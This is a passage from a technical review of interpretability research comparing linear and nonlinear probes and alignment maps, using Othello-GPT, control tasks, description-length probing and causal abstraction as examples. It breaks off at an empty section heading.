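*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) reports a nonlinear feature that governs whether two open chat models refuse a request, and finds that a linear map trained in the same way had far less effect. This comparison tests a linear alternative more directly than most do. But established linear methods had comparable effects when they changed the activations in many more places, so the result doesn't show that linear methods can't access the feature.

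The map itself may also have supplied the structure, since *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports near-perfect swap scores for nonlinear maps even on untrained language models. Kim found that the map worked best in the middle layers and poorly in early ones, which suggests that it can't produce the effect in every layer. Training the same map on a randomly initialised copy of each model would be a stronger control.

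## Nonlinear probes and the Othello-GPT board

The best-known candidate for a nonlinear feature in a transformer comes from Othello-GPT, a small network trained on moves from the board game Othello. In 2022, only a nonlinear probe seemed able to read the board from the network's activations, but within months a linear probe for a slightly different variable did better.

### A board that linear probes couldn't read

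In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can therefore change discs several squares away, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer with eight layers and 512-dimensional activations on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each token names the square where a player put a disc. The network was never given the board or the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a copy trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of just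 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on 20 to 23% of squares, depending on the layer, which was little better than the 27 to 29% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited the activations. To change a white disc to black, for example, they used gradient descent to adjust the activation for the latest move until the nonlinear probe classified that square as black. They repeated this at each later layer, because attention would otherwise bring back information about the original board. The network's predictions then mostly matched the legal moves on the edited board, even for boards that no legal game can reach. Li and colleagues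 concluded that the network had a nonlinear representation of the board and used it.

### Mine and yours

Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, who follow the same rules, so predicting the next move requires knowing which discs belong to the player about to move, but not their colour. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) therefore trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move.

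| Layer | Linear probe for colours | Nonlinear probe for colours | Linear probe for "mine" and "yours" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8% | 88.6% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 74.9% | 93.3% | 97.2% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 96.3% | 98.3% |
| 4 | 75.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| 5 | 74.9% | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| 6 | 74.8% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| 7 | 74.4% | 98.3% | 99.5% |

The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" beat the nonlinear probe for colours at every layer. It also made editing much simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activation at each layer. They counted an error whenever the network predicted a move that was illegal on the altered board or missed a legal one. With no edit, the network made 2.72 errors on average. Gradient descent through the nonlinear probe reduced this to 0.12, and adding the vector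 reduced it to 0.10.

Nanda's earlier write-up, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes how the idea came from a single neuron. On odd-numbered moves it responded when a particular square was white and another was black, and on even-numbered moves it responded to the opposite colours. Before the outcome was known, according to Nanda, Chris Olah predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing colours from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original study, thought the representation was nonlinear.

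### Colour as a product

Let s be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. For an occupied square, let r be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = r·s.

| Disc belongs to | To move | r | s | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | Black | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Player to move | White | +1 | −1 | White |
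| Opponent | Black | −1 | +1 | White |
| Opponent | White | −1 | −1 | Black |

If the four cases are equally common, the average of c·r is the average of r²·s, which is the average of s, or zero. The average of c·s is likewise zero. Colour is therefore uncorrelated with each factor, although the two together determine it exactly.

A linear rule on r and s, such as "black if r + s is greater than 1, otherwise white", can classify three of the four cases correctly, but not all four. The two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have the same midpoint as the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Any weighted sum of r and s therefore has the same average over both pairs, so no threshold can put the black cases on one side and the white cases on the other.

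Logistic regression does even worse than the best linear rule, because it gives r and s zero weight and can only guess. This roughly accounts for the error rates that Li and colleagues found. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would be wrong on 23.5% of squares. Their linear probes were wrong on 20 to 23%. The player who has just moved has also just captured some discs, so the four cases aren't quite equally common, which may explain the probes' small advantage over guessing.

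A hidden layer solves the problem with two neurons, because

c = |r + s| − 1 = ReLU(r + s) + ReLU(−r − s) − 1.

Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probe had learned something like this. With only even-numbered moves, s is nearly constant and c equals r or −r, so colour becomes linear. Nanda trained one linear probe on odd moves and another on even moves. Both were almost perfectly accurate, and their directions for colour were nearly negatives of each other.

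This account requires the network to represent s as well. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, found that a linear probe predicted whose turn it was with over 99% accuracy. Whose turn it is doesn't always match whether the move number is odd or even, because a player with no legal move has to pass. The network also uses this variable. When Baldwin added the direction for "black to move" in an early layer, the network rebuilt most of the board from the other player's point of view over the next few layers and predicted mostly legal moves for black.

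Interchange interventions could have made colour look strictly nonlinear. Suppose a researcher wants to copy a black disc from a game in which white is about to move into a game in which black is. In the first game r is −1, and copying that value into the second game produces a white disc. Copying s as well makes the disc black, but also changes the colour of every other disc on the board. No linear subspace isolates the colour of one square. This would not show that the network stores colour in a nonlinear code, because r and s are alternative features that together determine colour.

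The successful edits by Li and colleagues didn't reveal this because gradient descent could change the probe's prediction by changing r, and the network, which uses r, would respond correctly. An edit through a nonlinear probe can therefore show that the network uses something the probe reads, but not that it uses the variable the probe was trained to predict.

### How complete is the board?

Other work supports the linear result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and concluded that they all learn the board layout.

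But even with 99.6% accuracy per square, the probe would get all 64 squares right only 77% of the time if errors on different squares were independent. Nanda and colleagues also found that from about the middle of the game, the network's predictions of legal moves sometimes become correct in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. They suggest that the network has simpler ways of finding legal moves when few empty squares remain.

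Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that linear probes read squares that don't affect the next legal moves less accurately than squares that do. The gap appeared in every layer and grew with depth. To explain why the network represents the squares that don't affect the next move at all, they divided the training signal for a feature at one move into three parts: its help in predicting the next move, its help at later moves that attend back to this one, and the effect of weights that the network shares across positions and needs elsewhere. For these squares, the first part was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two were positive.

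Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what sequence models trained on Othello rely on when they generalise. They fine-tuned the models to output the board. When the predicted board was wrong, it often still had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. They also fine-tuned models on small datasets that gave each board a random label, and the models tended to treat two different boards more alike if they had the same legal moves. This doesn't contradict the probe results, since a network can contain information about the whole board and still generalise mainly from the part that matters for legal moves. But as Vafa and colleagues point out, if several descriptions of the board can be decoded from the activations, probing can't show which one the network uses.

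The linear probes also leave out how the squares relate to each other. They have 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead gave each square a vector q and each state a vector f, and computed the score for a combination as

qᵀBf,

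where B is a matrix that depends linearly on the activation. This probe also reached 99% accuracy, with about 57,000 parameters instead of 98,000. The vectors for the squares formed a curved surface on which the rows and columns of the board were visible. Edits based on this probe worked about as well as edits with the linear directions. For any fixed q and f the score is still a linear function of the activation, so the result adds structure to the linear representation without making it nonlinear.

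The directions for different squares aren't entirely separate, either. When Baldwin tried to change a corner disc, the disc diagonally next to it changed as well. This could be because the network's own directions overlap, or because the probe relied on a correlation between the two squares.

### Whose computation?

Even a linear probe can decode a variable that the network didn't need to represent for its training task. Baldwin generated new games, each with a preferred corner, in which players usually chose the legal move closest to that corner. A linear probe identified the preferred corner with 99% accuracy in a network trained on these games, but it also reached 93% in the original network, which had been trained only on random games. Discs pile up near the preferred corner, so the preference can be decoded from a representation of the board. Only the six-point difference in accuracy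 is evidence that the new network represents the preference itself, and Baldwin's attempts to change the preference by adding a vector had mixed results.

A nonlinear probe has many more ways than a linear one to compute the board itself instead of reading it from the activation. Nanda describes the extreme case, in which a very powerful probe reads only the list of moves from the activation and then applies the rules of Othello to work out the board. Hewitt and Liang argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

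Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is a partial safeguard against a probe computing the board itself. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes failed on the untrained network, so they weren't working out the whole board from the moves. But the comparison couldn't show how much the probes still had to compute from the trained network's activations, which for colour was a single multiplication.

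### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence as one of 45 types, such as a singular noun or a past-tense verb. In the matching control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always have label 12 and "ran" label 31. The labels follow no rule, so the probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

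They tested this on activations from ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one, but was much better at memorising. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, adding a hidden layer raised accuracy from 89.0% to 92.3%. The same probe scored 93.0% on random labels, so the gain isn't clear evidence of nonlinear structure. Hewitt and Liang found that fewer hidden neurons, less training data or a penalty on large weights could make nonlinear probes more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training and was the most popular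 remedy, didn't reliably help.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) adapts this idea to compare linear and nonlinear probes. It subtracts the linear probe's selectivity from the nonlinear probe's, and treats a negative difference as a sign that the extra capacity is picking up spurious patterns. Evidence for nonlinear features would require a clearly positive difference. For the two larger probes in the table, the difference is 4.5 − 26.0 = −21.5.

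Adding a hidden layer to a probe doesn't always improve its accuracy. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes small networks trained on formal tasks such as tracking nested brackets. In one set of these networks, a linear probe reached an accuracy of only 0.560 in one layer, and a probe with a hidden layer reached 0.525. Such a result makes a simple nonlinear code unlikely but can't rule out a complicated one. An ordinary nonlinear probe also missed the magnitude code almost completely in the small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues studied.

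*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out a problem with control tasks. Success on random labels depends partly on how easily the probe can recognise each word from the activations, although the method attributes that success to the probe alone. In that paper, a prompt-based probe scored 74% on a part-of-speech control task, which would make it the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

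Random labels also test for only one shortcut, memorising words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests for another, detecting a state's position. Its probes predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. States early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and a second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they detected more than position.

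None of these controls would have exposed the mistake about Othello-GPT. The nonlinear probe for colour could have worked with just two hidden neurons and without memorising anything, so it should have been highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but the activation encodes colour only in the sense that it contains enough information to compute it. Training separate linear probes on each player's moves was more informative than a random-label control would have been, though a researcher has to suspect that whose turn it is matters before trying it.

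### Measuring effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure that also accounts for the effort needed to achieve it. Suppose two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If a probe predicts the correct label with probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.01 bits. A good probe therefore shortens the message, but the receiver also needs the probe.

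In their online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and both people retrain the same probe after each block. The total length is

L = t₁·log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁).

Here K is the number of possible labels, and t₁ is the number of labels sent before any probe is trained. The probe pᵢ, trained on everything sent so far, predicts the next block of labels yᵢ₊₁ from the activations xᵢ₊₁. A pattern that the probe can learn from a few examples shortens the code from early on, whereas a long list of exceptions keeps adding bits until the probe has seen nearly all of them. A second version sends the probe's weights explicitly and includes the bits needed to encode them in the total. The two versions gave similar results.

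Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. In ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings, accuracy was 97.5% on the real labels and 91.9% on the random ones, but the message took 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. In the embeddings themselves, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but their message was still longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. The results changed little across ten probe designs, so a researcher doesn't need to find the right number of hidden neurons first.

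This suits nonlinear features better than requiring all probes to be linear. A variable stored as distance from the origin would have a short description if the probe could compute squares or absolute values, but so would the colour of an Othello disc. Comparing several candidate variables might help, since "mine" should take fewer bits than "black", which needs the same direction multiplied by a variable for whose turn it is. However, the probe could use the same turn variable for all 64 squares, so the difference might be small. A shorter description also wouldn't show which variable the network uses.

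### Answers that only a nonlinear probe could read

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) used a nonlinear probe with a control task on much larger models. The study concerns function vectors, directions that make a model perform a task such as giving the opposite of a word. Nadaf computed each vector as the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. Adding the vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples often made the model perform the task.

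Nadaf tested whether the answer was already readable in activations from prompts without examples. The study covered 72 cases, 12 tasks in each of six models, and used three decoders of increasing complexity. The first, known as the logit lens, applied the model's own output layer to the activations of earlier layers. The second did the same after rescaling and shifting each coordinate. The third was a probe with 1,024 hidden neurons, tested on inputs it hadn't seen in training. A decoder counted as successful if the right answer was among its top ten tokens for more than 10% of inputs. The nonlinear probe also had to beat a control probe, trained with the answers shuffled among the inputs, by at least five percentage points.

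| Simplest decoder that found the answer | Cases |
|---|---|
| Output layer | 61 |
| Output layer after rescaling | 1 |
| Nonlinear probe | 5 |
| None | 5 |

The clearest of the five nonlinear cases was the task of naming a word's first letter, in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The output layer identified the letter for 8% of inputs. The nonlinear probe identified it for 91%, compared with 35% for the control.

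The control made the most difference on the task of naming an object's colour. The control probe scored 88 to 99% in the six models and matched or beat the nonlinear probe in every one, so the nonlinear probe's 82 to 88% is not the strong evidence it would normally be. There are so few common colours that a probe can usually include the right one in its top ten by listing the most frequent colours, whatever the object.

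Nadaf concludes that the model had encoded the answer nonlinearly in the five cases that passed the control. These cases show that the output layer misses information, but they aren't yet evidence of nonlinear features, because none of the three decoders was an ordinary trained linear probe. The output layer reads each token along one fixed direction, and rescaling coordinates can't rotate those directions freely. With or without rescaling, the output layer would miss a first letter stored along some other direction, although a linear probe could read it perfectly.

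In one of the five, capital cities in Llama 3.1 8B, the probe did best at layer 2 of 32. That early, it may have been working out the capital from the country's identity instead of reading a capital that the model had already retrieved. The five cases that no decoder could read are also ambiguous. Function vectors might give the model an instruction and leave the later layers to compute the answer, which is how Nadaf interprets them. If so, there may be no answer to decode from a prompt that contains neither the vector nor any examples.

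### Translating activations into text

All these probes need labels. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to explain their own activations. A researcher gives the trained model an activation and a question in ordinary language, and the model answers in text. It is trained on many different tasks, but researchers can ask about a new concept without new labels. Because the model is a large nonlinear network, it could in principle read a circle, a radius or a product as easily as a direction.

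Karvonen and colleagues report that their decoders work in settings unlike those they were trained on, and that they match or exceed the best existing interpretability methods on benchmarks for auditing models. These results are good evidence that the decoders' answers are often correct and useful, but weaker evidence about how the model stores the information, because a decoder with a language model's knowledge can infer far more than a probe with one hidden layer. For example, a decoder given an activation that represents only "Paris" could mention France. Similarly, a suitably trained decoder given an activation from Othello-GPT could combine "mine" with "white to move" and correctly report a white disc.

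A search for nonlinear features has to establish whether the model or the decoder makes this inference, although an auditor may not mind as long as the answer is true. A benchmark that scores only the answers can't establish this. One useful control, following Baldwin's example, would test the decoder on a property that the model has had no reason to represent but that follows from other things it does represent. If the decoder does nearly as well on that property, its success on the real target is weak evidence that the model represents the target. Editing activations until the decoder gives a different answer wouldn't be enough either, since Li and colleagues did this with their nonlinear probe for colour, and the edits worked.

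## Interventions through nonlinear maps

Changing an activation and observing the output usually gives stronger evidence than a probe, because it shows how the model uses the information. But changing a strictly nonlinear variable requires editing the activation through a nonlinear map, and a flexible enough map can produce the expected change in the output by itself.

### What a successful swap should show

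Researchers justify these tests with causal abstraction, a theory that *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents as a foundation for interpretability. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be matched to parts of the network so that changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching part.

For example, suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs show the same relation (the objects match in both pairs or differ in both). One algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. Replacing its result for the first pair with the result from another input may flip its answer. If the network implements this algorithm, copying the part of its activation that encodes this result from the other input should flip the network's answer in the same cases.

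In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues describe a hand-built network in which the neurons that encode a variable are easy to find. The objects are single numbers, and two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero exactly when the objects are equal, so copying the two neurons' values copies the variable. Variables are rarely this easy to locate in trained networks, so researchers first re-express the activation with an alignment map φ, an invertible function meant to give each variable its own coordinates. In distributed alignment search, φ is a rotation. The procedure is the same for any other invertible map: apply φ to the activations from two inputs, swap the variable's coordinates, apply φ⁻¹ and let the network continue. A swap succeeds if the network's output matches the algorithm's output when its variable is swapped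 in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that succeed on pairs of inputs held out from training.

A nonlinear map can isolate variables that no rotation can. Suppose a model stores "no" as a radius of 1 and "yes" as a radius of 2 in some plane, and stores another variable as the angle. The base activation is (0, 1), a "no" at 90 degrees, and the source activation is (2, 0), a "yes" at 0 degrees. Copying only the answer from the source to the base should give (0, 2). No rotation allows this swap, and no single linear map gives the right result for every pair of inputs. But if the nonlinear map φ converts the plane to polar coordinates, a researcher can copy the radius and leave the angle unchanged.

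*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* compares three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activation unchanged, so each variable must have its own neurons, which the researchers choose by a greedy search. The linear map is a rotation or reflection, so each variable must have its own linear subspace. The third is a reversible network, which divides the activation into halves a and b and computes

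a′ = a + F(b), b′ = b + G(a′),

where F and G are small neural networks. Subtracting G(a′) from b′ recovers b, and subtracting F(b) from a′ then recovers a. The map is therefore invertible however complicated F and G are, and stacking more layers makes it more flexible.

### Any algorithm fits any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

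1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them all, as with texts or digital images.
2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that produces it as the clear first choice.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own slot, in the right order, with at least one slot to spare in every layer.
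5. The network solves the task.

These are weak assumptions for a language model. The paper proves that the second holds with probability 1 for a transformer with random weights, if the weights have unlimited precision. The third can fail because some models have tokens they can never rank first, but this seems to be rare.

The proof starts with the activations the network produces when it runs normally. There are only countably many of these, so φ can assign each one a different number and put that number in every slot. Any single slot then identifies the whole input and so determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.

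Suppose the base input has the number 3 and the source has the number 7. Swapping the first slot gives (7, 3, 3, …). No ordinary input produces this vector, so we can choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. The vector identifies both inputs, so it determines what the algorithm would output after the swap. The third assumption guarantees that some activation makes the network give that output, and φ⁻¹ sends the vector there. Nearby activations give the same output, so every mixed vector can have its own activation, which keeps the map invertible. Without the spare slot, a swap could remove all information about the base input.

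In this construction, φ⁻¹ contains the algorithm as a lookup table, and the network only needs to turn the chosen activation into an output. Real hardware couldn't hold such a map for every possible text, since a 32-bit number has only about four billion values. But the theorem shows that a perfect score, by itself, isn't evidence about the network.

A misleading map can also be very simple. In Othello-GPT, a disc's colour is c = r·s, where r indicates whether the disc belongs to the player about to move and s indicates whose turn it is. No linear subspace isolates c, but a map that replaces r with r·s and keeps s gives c its own coordinate. Suppose white is about to move in the source game and black in the base game. Copying c = +1 (black) from the source to the base and converting back gives r = c·s = +1, which means the disc belongs to the player about to move and is therefore black, as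 intended. The network should then predict the right moves, although it uses r and has no separate code for c.

### What the trained maps could do

The researchers first tested small networks with three layers of 16 neurons on the task with two pairs of objects, where each object was a list of four random numbers. With linear maps, swapping the results for the two pairs worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, it worked almost perfectly in every layer. A researcher using only linear maps would therefore have concluded that the variables become harder to isolate in later layers. On an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map still scored over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

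A second experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers knew. Let p, q and r represent whether each of three pairs of objects matches. The task was to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)". The formula "q and (p or r)" always gives the same answer but uses different intermediate variables. The researchers trained one network to use the first formula and another to use the second.

| Swaps from the second layer on | Formula the network uses | Other formula |
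|---|---|---|
| First network, linear map | Near 100% | About 75% |
| First network, nonlinear map | Near 100% | Nearly the same |
| Second network, linear map | Near 100% | About 65% |
| Second network, nonlinear map | 100% | 100% |

This is perhaps the most damaging result for nonlinear maps, because a correct answer was available and the score no longer picked it out.

The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on prompts such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". In the algorithm they tested, one variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and the model then outputs the other name. Only the two larger of the four sizes tested (160 and 410 million parameters) learned the task. With a nonlinear map, swaps were nearly perfect in models of all four sizes when their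 weights were random. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smaller models after training, although less accurately.

The theorem's fifth assumption is there so that runs without a swap also give the right output. The accuracy score counts only runs with a swap, in which the map can steer the output, so a model that can't do the task might still score well.

Less flexible maps did distinguish trained from untrained models. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and linear maps came close only at the end, roughly following the model's own performance.

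### Testing the maps on new inputs

One reply to the theorem is that it proves only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on inputs it wasn't trained on. One of the tested algorithms supports this reply. It stores the first object and computes the answer from it later, and no map trained on the full data scored much above 50%. With only 1,000 training examples, a reversible network reached over 99% on those examples, so it could memorise a small set but couldn't learn the general map. The studied model's activations distinguished all 1.28 million inputs that the researchers checked, so the maps probably failed because their capacity was limited.

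But the other maps did work on held-out data, so that reply is insufficient as it stands. For the Pythia models, the held-out sentences were new but used the same names as the training sentences. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the map failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still worked perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. The earlier success on the random model therefore seems to have depended on memorising the names.

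Requiring a map to work on new kinds of input is a good test, but it doesn't catch every false positive. In the task with pairs of objects, every held-out object was a new list of random numbers, and the map for the random network still scored over 80%. The random network had preserved enough of its input for the map itself to learn how to compare objects. Testing on new inputs can detect when a map has memorised its training data, but not when it has learned the rule. The map for Othello colours would also pass, because colour equals r·s in every game.

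### Limiting the map, or comparing with random networks

Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem, but makes strictly nonlinear variables impossible to find. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. A looser restriction finds more real variables but also more false ones, and nobody has a principled way to choose how loose it should be. Probes have the same problem, which control tasks and description lengths were attempts to solve. The researchers say their results for linear maps on Pythia incline them towards the linear representation hypothesis for this task, but they can't justify this formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

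One could instead report the simplest map that works. For the Pythia model, the number of layers the map needed fell during training, which suggests that the variable became easier to access. But the number of layers is only a rough measure of complexity, because a reversible network might need several layers to approximate polar coordinates, which take one line to write down.

A random network is a useful baseline when the map is weak enough to fail on it. If an eight-layer map scores nearly 100% both before and after training, the comparison is uninformative. If a one-layer map succeeds only after training, then training changed something relevant, though it may only have made the variable easier to compute from other variables, as with colour in Othello-GPT. The baseline can also be too high. For example, the two smallest Pythia models scored better with random weights than after training.

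### Implementation and explanation

Geiger and colleagues, who helped develop causal abstraction, accept the theorem. They compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition of implementation, almost any physical system implements any computation. They keep the loose definition but deny that satisfying it is enough for a good explanation. A researcher can still use an unrestricted map to control the network as the algorithm prescribes, and they are willing to call this implementation.

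The maps for the algorithm that stores the first object were strikingly hard to learn, and even reversible networks with several layers failed to learn them. The researchers say this about the maps in general, but it isn't true of the other algorithms, although training could be unreliable. In one run the loss barely moved for about 2,000 steps before it suddenly dropped, and the researchers never found a working map for one of five differently trained versions of the Pythia model.

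Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should predict what a system will do in new situations, including after further training. Their example is a child who can judge whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child has learned the general algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also manage the task with arrows. They argue that an algorithm is more likely to support such predictions when the parts that carry it are native to how the system works. They cite Huang and others (2025), who found that locating an algorithm's variables helped predict how well a language model would do on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in another currency. That evidence comes from linear maps, so it is unclear whether variables found through nonlinear maps would be as useful for prediction.

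A stricter requirement is to explain how later layers read the variable. In the theorem's proof, they don't read the slot, because φ⁻¹ has already computed the answer and output an activation that produces it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) similarly argues that agreement between an algorithm and a network under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable.

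An explanation of a variable stored as a radius could identify neurons in the next layer that compute something like |x| + |y|. For the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate one curve relative to another. For disc colour in Othello-GPT, the same search should lead to components that read r, which would reveal the mistake. Searching for these components takes much more work than training a map, but it doesn't depend on how flexible the map is.

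### Linear maps can mislead too

The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, but interventions through them can also be misleading. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers and four others, shows how a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some property and another that changes the output.

In a simplified version of their thought experiment, a neuron g is −1 for male subjects and +1 for female ones, and no later layer uses it. Another direction, n, controls the verb: −1 gives "is" and +1 gives "are". "The man" is at (g, n) = (−1, −1) and "the woman" is at (1, −1), since both are singular. The invertible linear map (g, n) → (g, n − g) moves the man to (−1, 0) and the woman to (1, −2). Copying the woman's first coordinate to the man gives (1, 0), which maps back to (g, n) = (1, 1). The model would then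 continue "The man next to the counter" with "are", as if gender controlled the number of the verb.

Sutter and colleagues call such a result a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can produce one whenever both directions exist and each group of inputs clusters tightly enough along the first. The clusters must be tight because the map has to amplify the difference between groups enough to change the output, without amplifying the differences within a group enough to do the same. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations. Makelov and others (2024) earlier described a special case in which the first direction has no effect on later layers.

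In Pythia 1B, a rotation followed by a free linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates was enough to make gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

The researchers also used the nonlinear map to search for the carried digit in two-digit addition, which rotations had failed to isolate in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps worked with the new map. But when the researchers removed the plane it had found, the model's accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left accuracy at 99.1% on average. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't use the plane to carry, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

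The researchers also moved activations to points all over the plane and recorded how the output changed, and the results support the same conclusion. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the carried digit, sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed along the other. The researchers point out that the model may still represent the carried digit in some nonlinear way that this map didn't capture.

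These checks are harder to use with a nonlinear map. Once a researcher has found a plane, they can remove it without the map, but a variable found through a nonlinear map may have no plane to remove. To erase that variable, the researcher has to set its slot to a fixed value and apply φ⁻¹. An unrestricted φ⁻¹ can turn the result into an activation that produces any output.

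## Telling a missed feature from one the model learned instead

Suppose a linear probe or an SAE fails to find a target variable, and a nonlinear probe then reads it with high accuracy. The usual inference, as *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) puts it, is that a significant gap between the two kinds of probe indicates a nonlinear representation. Lee and colleagues mention such a gap for grammar, where a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. But at least four explanations fit a gap like this:

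1. The model stores the target nonlinearly, and later layers use it.
2. The model stores an alternative feature linearly, and the probe computes the target from it, as happened with disc colours in Othello-GPT.
3. The activation contains the information, but no later layer uses it.
4. The probe does the work, computing the target from whatever the activation retains of the input. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) makes the point that if a probe can approximate any function, its own power may produce the positive result.

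The explanations overlap. A model can leave information unused whether it represents that information linearly or not, and the second and fourth explanations differ mainly in how much the probe has to compute. Still, the explanations predict different results in several tests.

| Test | Nonlinear code | Alternative feature | Unused information | Probe does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe in a fixed context | Usually fails | Succeeds, but the direction depends on the context | Depends on the form | Usually fails |
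| Nonlinear probe after erasing the alternative | Stays accurate | Falls to chance | Depends on the form | Usually stays accurate |
| Edit that changes the target but not the alternative | Output changes | Output stays the same | Output stays the same | Output stays the same |
| Weights of later layers | Decode the target | Read the alternative | Read neither | Read other things |
| Same probe on an untrained network | Fails | Usually fails | May succeed | Usually succeeds |

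### Fixing the context

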